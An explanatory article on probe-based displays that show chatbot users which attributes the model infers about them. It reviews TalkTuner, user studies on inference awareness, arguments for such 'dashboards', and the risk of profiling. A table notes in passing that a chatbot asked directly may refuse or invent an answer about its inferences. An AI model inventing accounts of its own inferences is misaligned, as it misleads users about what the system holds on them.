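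In one study, 18 regular chatbot users saw a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences misrepresented them, while others were correct but concerned things they didn't want the system to infer. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so.

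| What the user sees | Where it comes from | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner's bars | Probes on the model's activations | Covers only the chosen attributes |
| ChatGPT's memory summary | Information kept from past chats and other sources | Omits what the model infers as it replies |
| Answer to a direct question | New text from the chatbot | The chatbot may refuse or invent an answer |
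| Inferences from Monteiro and colleagues' tool | A language model reading the chat history | The chatbot may never have made these inferences |

Without such a display, people have to guess what their messages reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 Americans could do this with short synthetic texts. Each text allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely it was that each attribute could be inferred. They identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with a random baseline of 40%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The baseline is 40% if a fifth of random answers are the neutral middle option, but 50% if none are, so the participants may have done no better than chance.

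Participants then tried to rewrite the texts to prevent the inference and succeeded in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid the level of education, but rewording the rest of the sentence and leaving "MBA" in place did not. Participants hadn't written the texts themselves, so they may have taken less care than they would with real messages.

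### Why outsiders can't build this for ChatGPT

A probe needs activations, and services such as ChatGPT give outsiders only text. Running the probes takes little computing power. TalkTuner's 12 categories require 12 dot products of 5,120 numbers each, or 61,440 multiplications, which is far less work than generating a single token. The appended sentences add some processing, but the whole system ran on one graphics processor.

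A probe trained on Llama can't directly read another model's activations, because each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. An outsider could feed a ChatGPT conversation to Llama and display the result, but that would show Llama's model of the user, not ChatGPT's. Companies can read their own models' activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a display for a closed chatbot depends on the company that runs it.

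Weaver describes a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center where participants proposed giving users access to the traits inferred about them and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. A company's own display would still need outside checks, because users couldn't tell whether it left out an embarrassing attribute or used a bad probe. Auditors with access to the activations could compare the readings with the model's replies, with and without steering.

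### For and against showing it

In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that chatbots need instruments, as cars need fuel gauges. Even a few readings could help users correct a wrong assumption or notice that an answer depends on who they seem to be. They would give special prominence to a sign that the model was judging the user negatively. They also think instruments could aid regulation by helping people agree on limits, as speedometers do for speed.

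But they don't think a display should show everything. Gender may matter for advice on clothes, but inferring it automatically causes many problems, and an accurate estimate of a programmer's skill might insult them. They suggest borrowing three tests from a saying about speech, which ask "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" The first is already hard to pass, because the published probe scores are a limited guide to accuracy on ordinary conversations.

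Later experiments have mostly displayed the chatbot's traits rather than the user's. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed chatbots and saw traits predicted from the activations. They had misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The display increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs, which suggests that a display can reassure people even when it isn't useful to them. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports a randomised study of 246 participants in which a display of activations did make people better at predicting and evaluating a chatbot's behaviour.

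*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) comes closer to a user model. One of its interfaces has a slider for preferences such as cost, and another shows a preference the system has inferred. But most tools that expose a model's internals are for expert auditors, Huang, Yeh and colleagues write in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026). Their proposal to let people inspect how a model represents them is speculative.

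Researchers could test whether showing people the user model helps by randomly assigning them to see their own readings, no readings, or readings from someone else's conversation. If someone else's readings raised trust as much as their own, the increase would come from the presence of a display rather than its content.

The most serious objection is that the same probe can be used for profiling. A reading that shows a user what income the chatbot assumes could also be shown to a seller. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealership's AI assistant that learns, over a friendly conversation, how much the buyer is ready to spend. Hiding the reading from the buyer wouldn't prevent this, because the dealership could still compute it. But to build a display, someone has to turn a pattern in the activations into a labelled value, which is easy to store or sell.

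Corrections add to the privacy risk because someone who pins their socioeconomic status to "low" replaces the system's guess with a confirmed answer. A company could reduce this risk by using readings and pins only during the conversation and then deleting them, although users would have to trust it to do so. Showing a reading is most justified when the attribute already affects the replies or the company already records it, because the display gives users a chance to object. A new reading of a sensitive attribute with no known effect on the replies offers users little and creates more personal data to protect.
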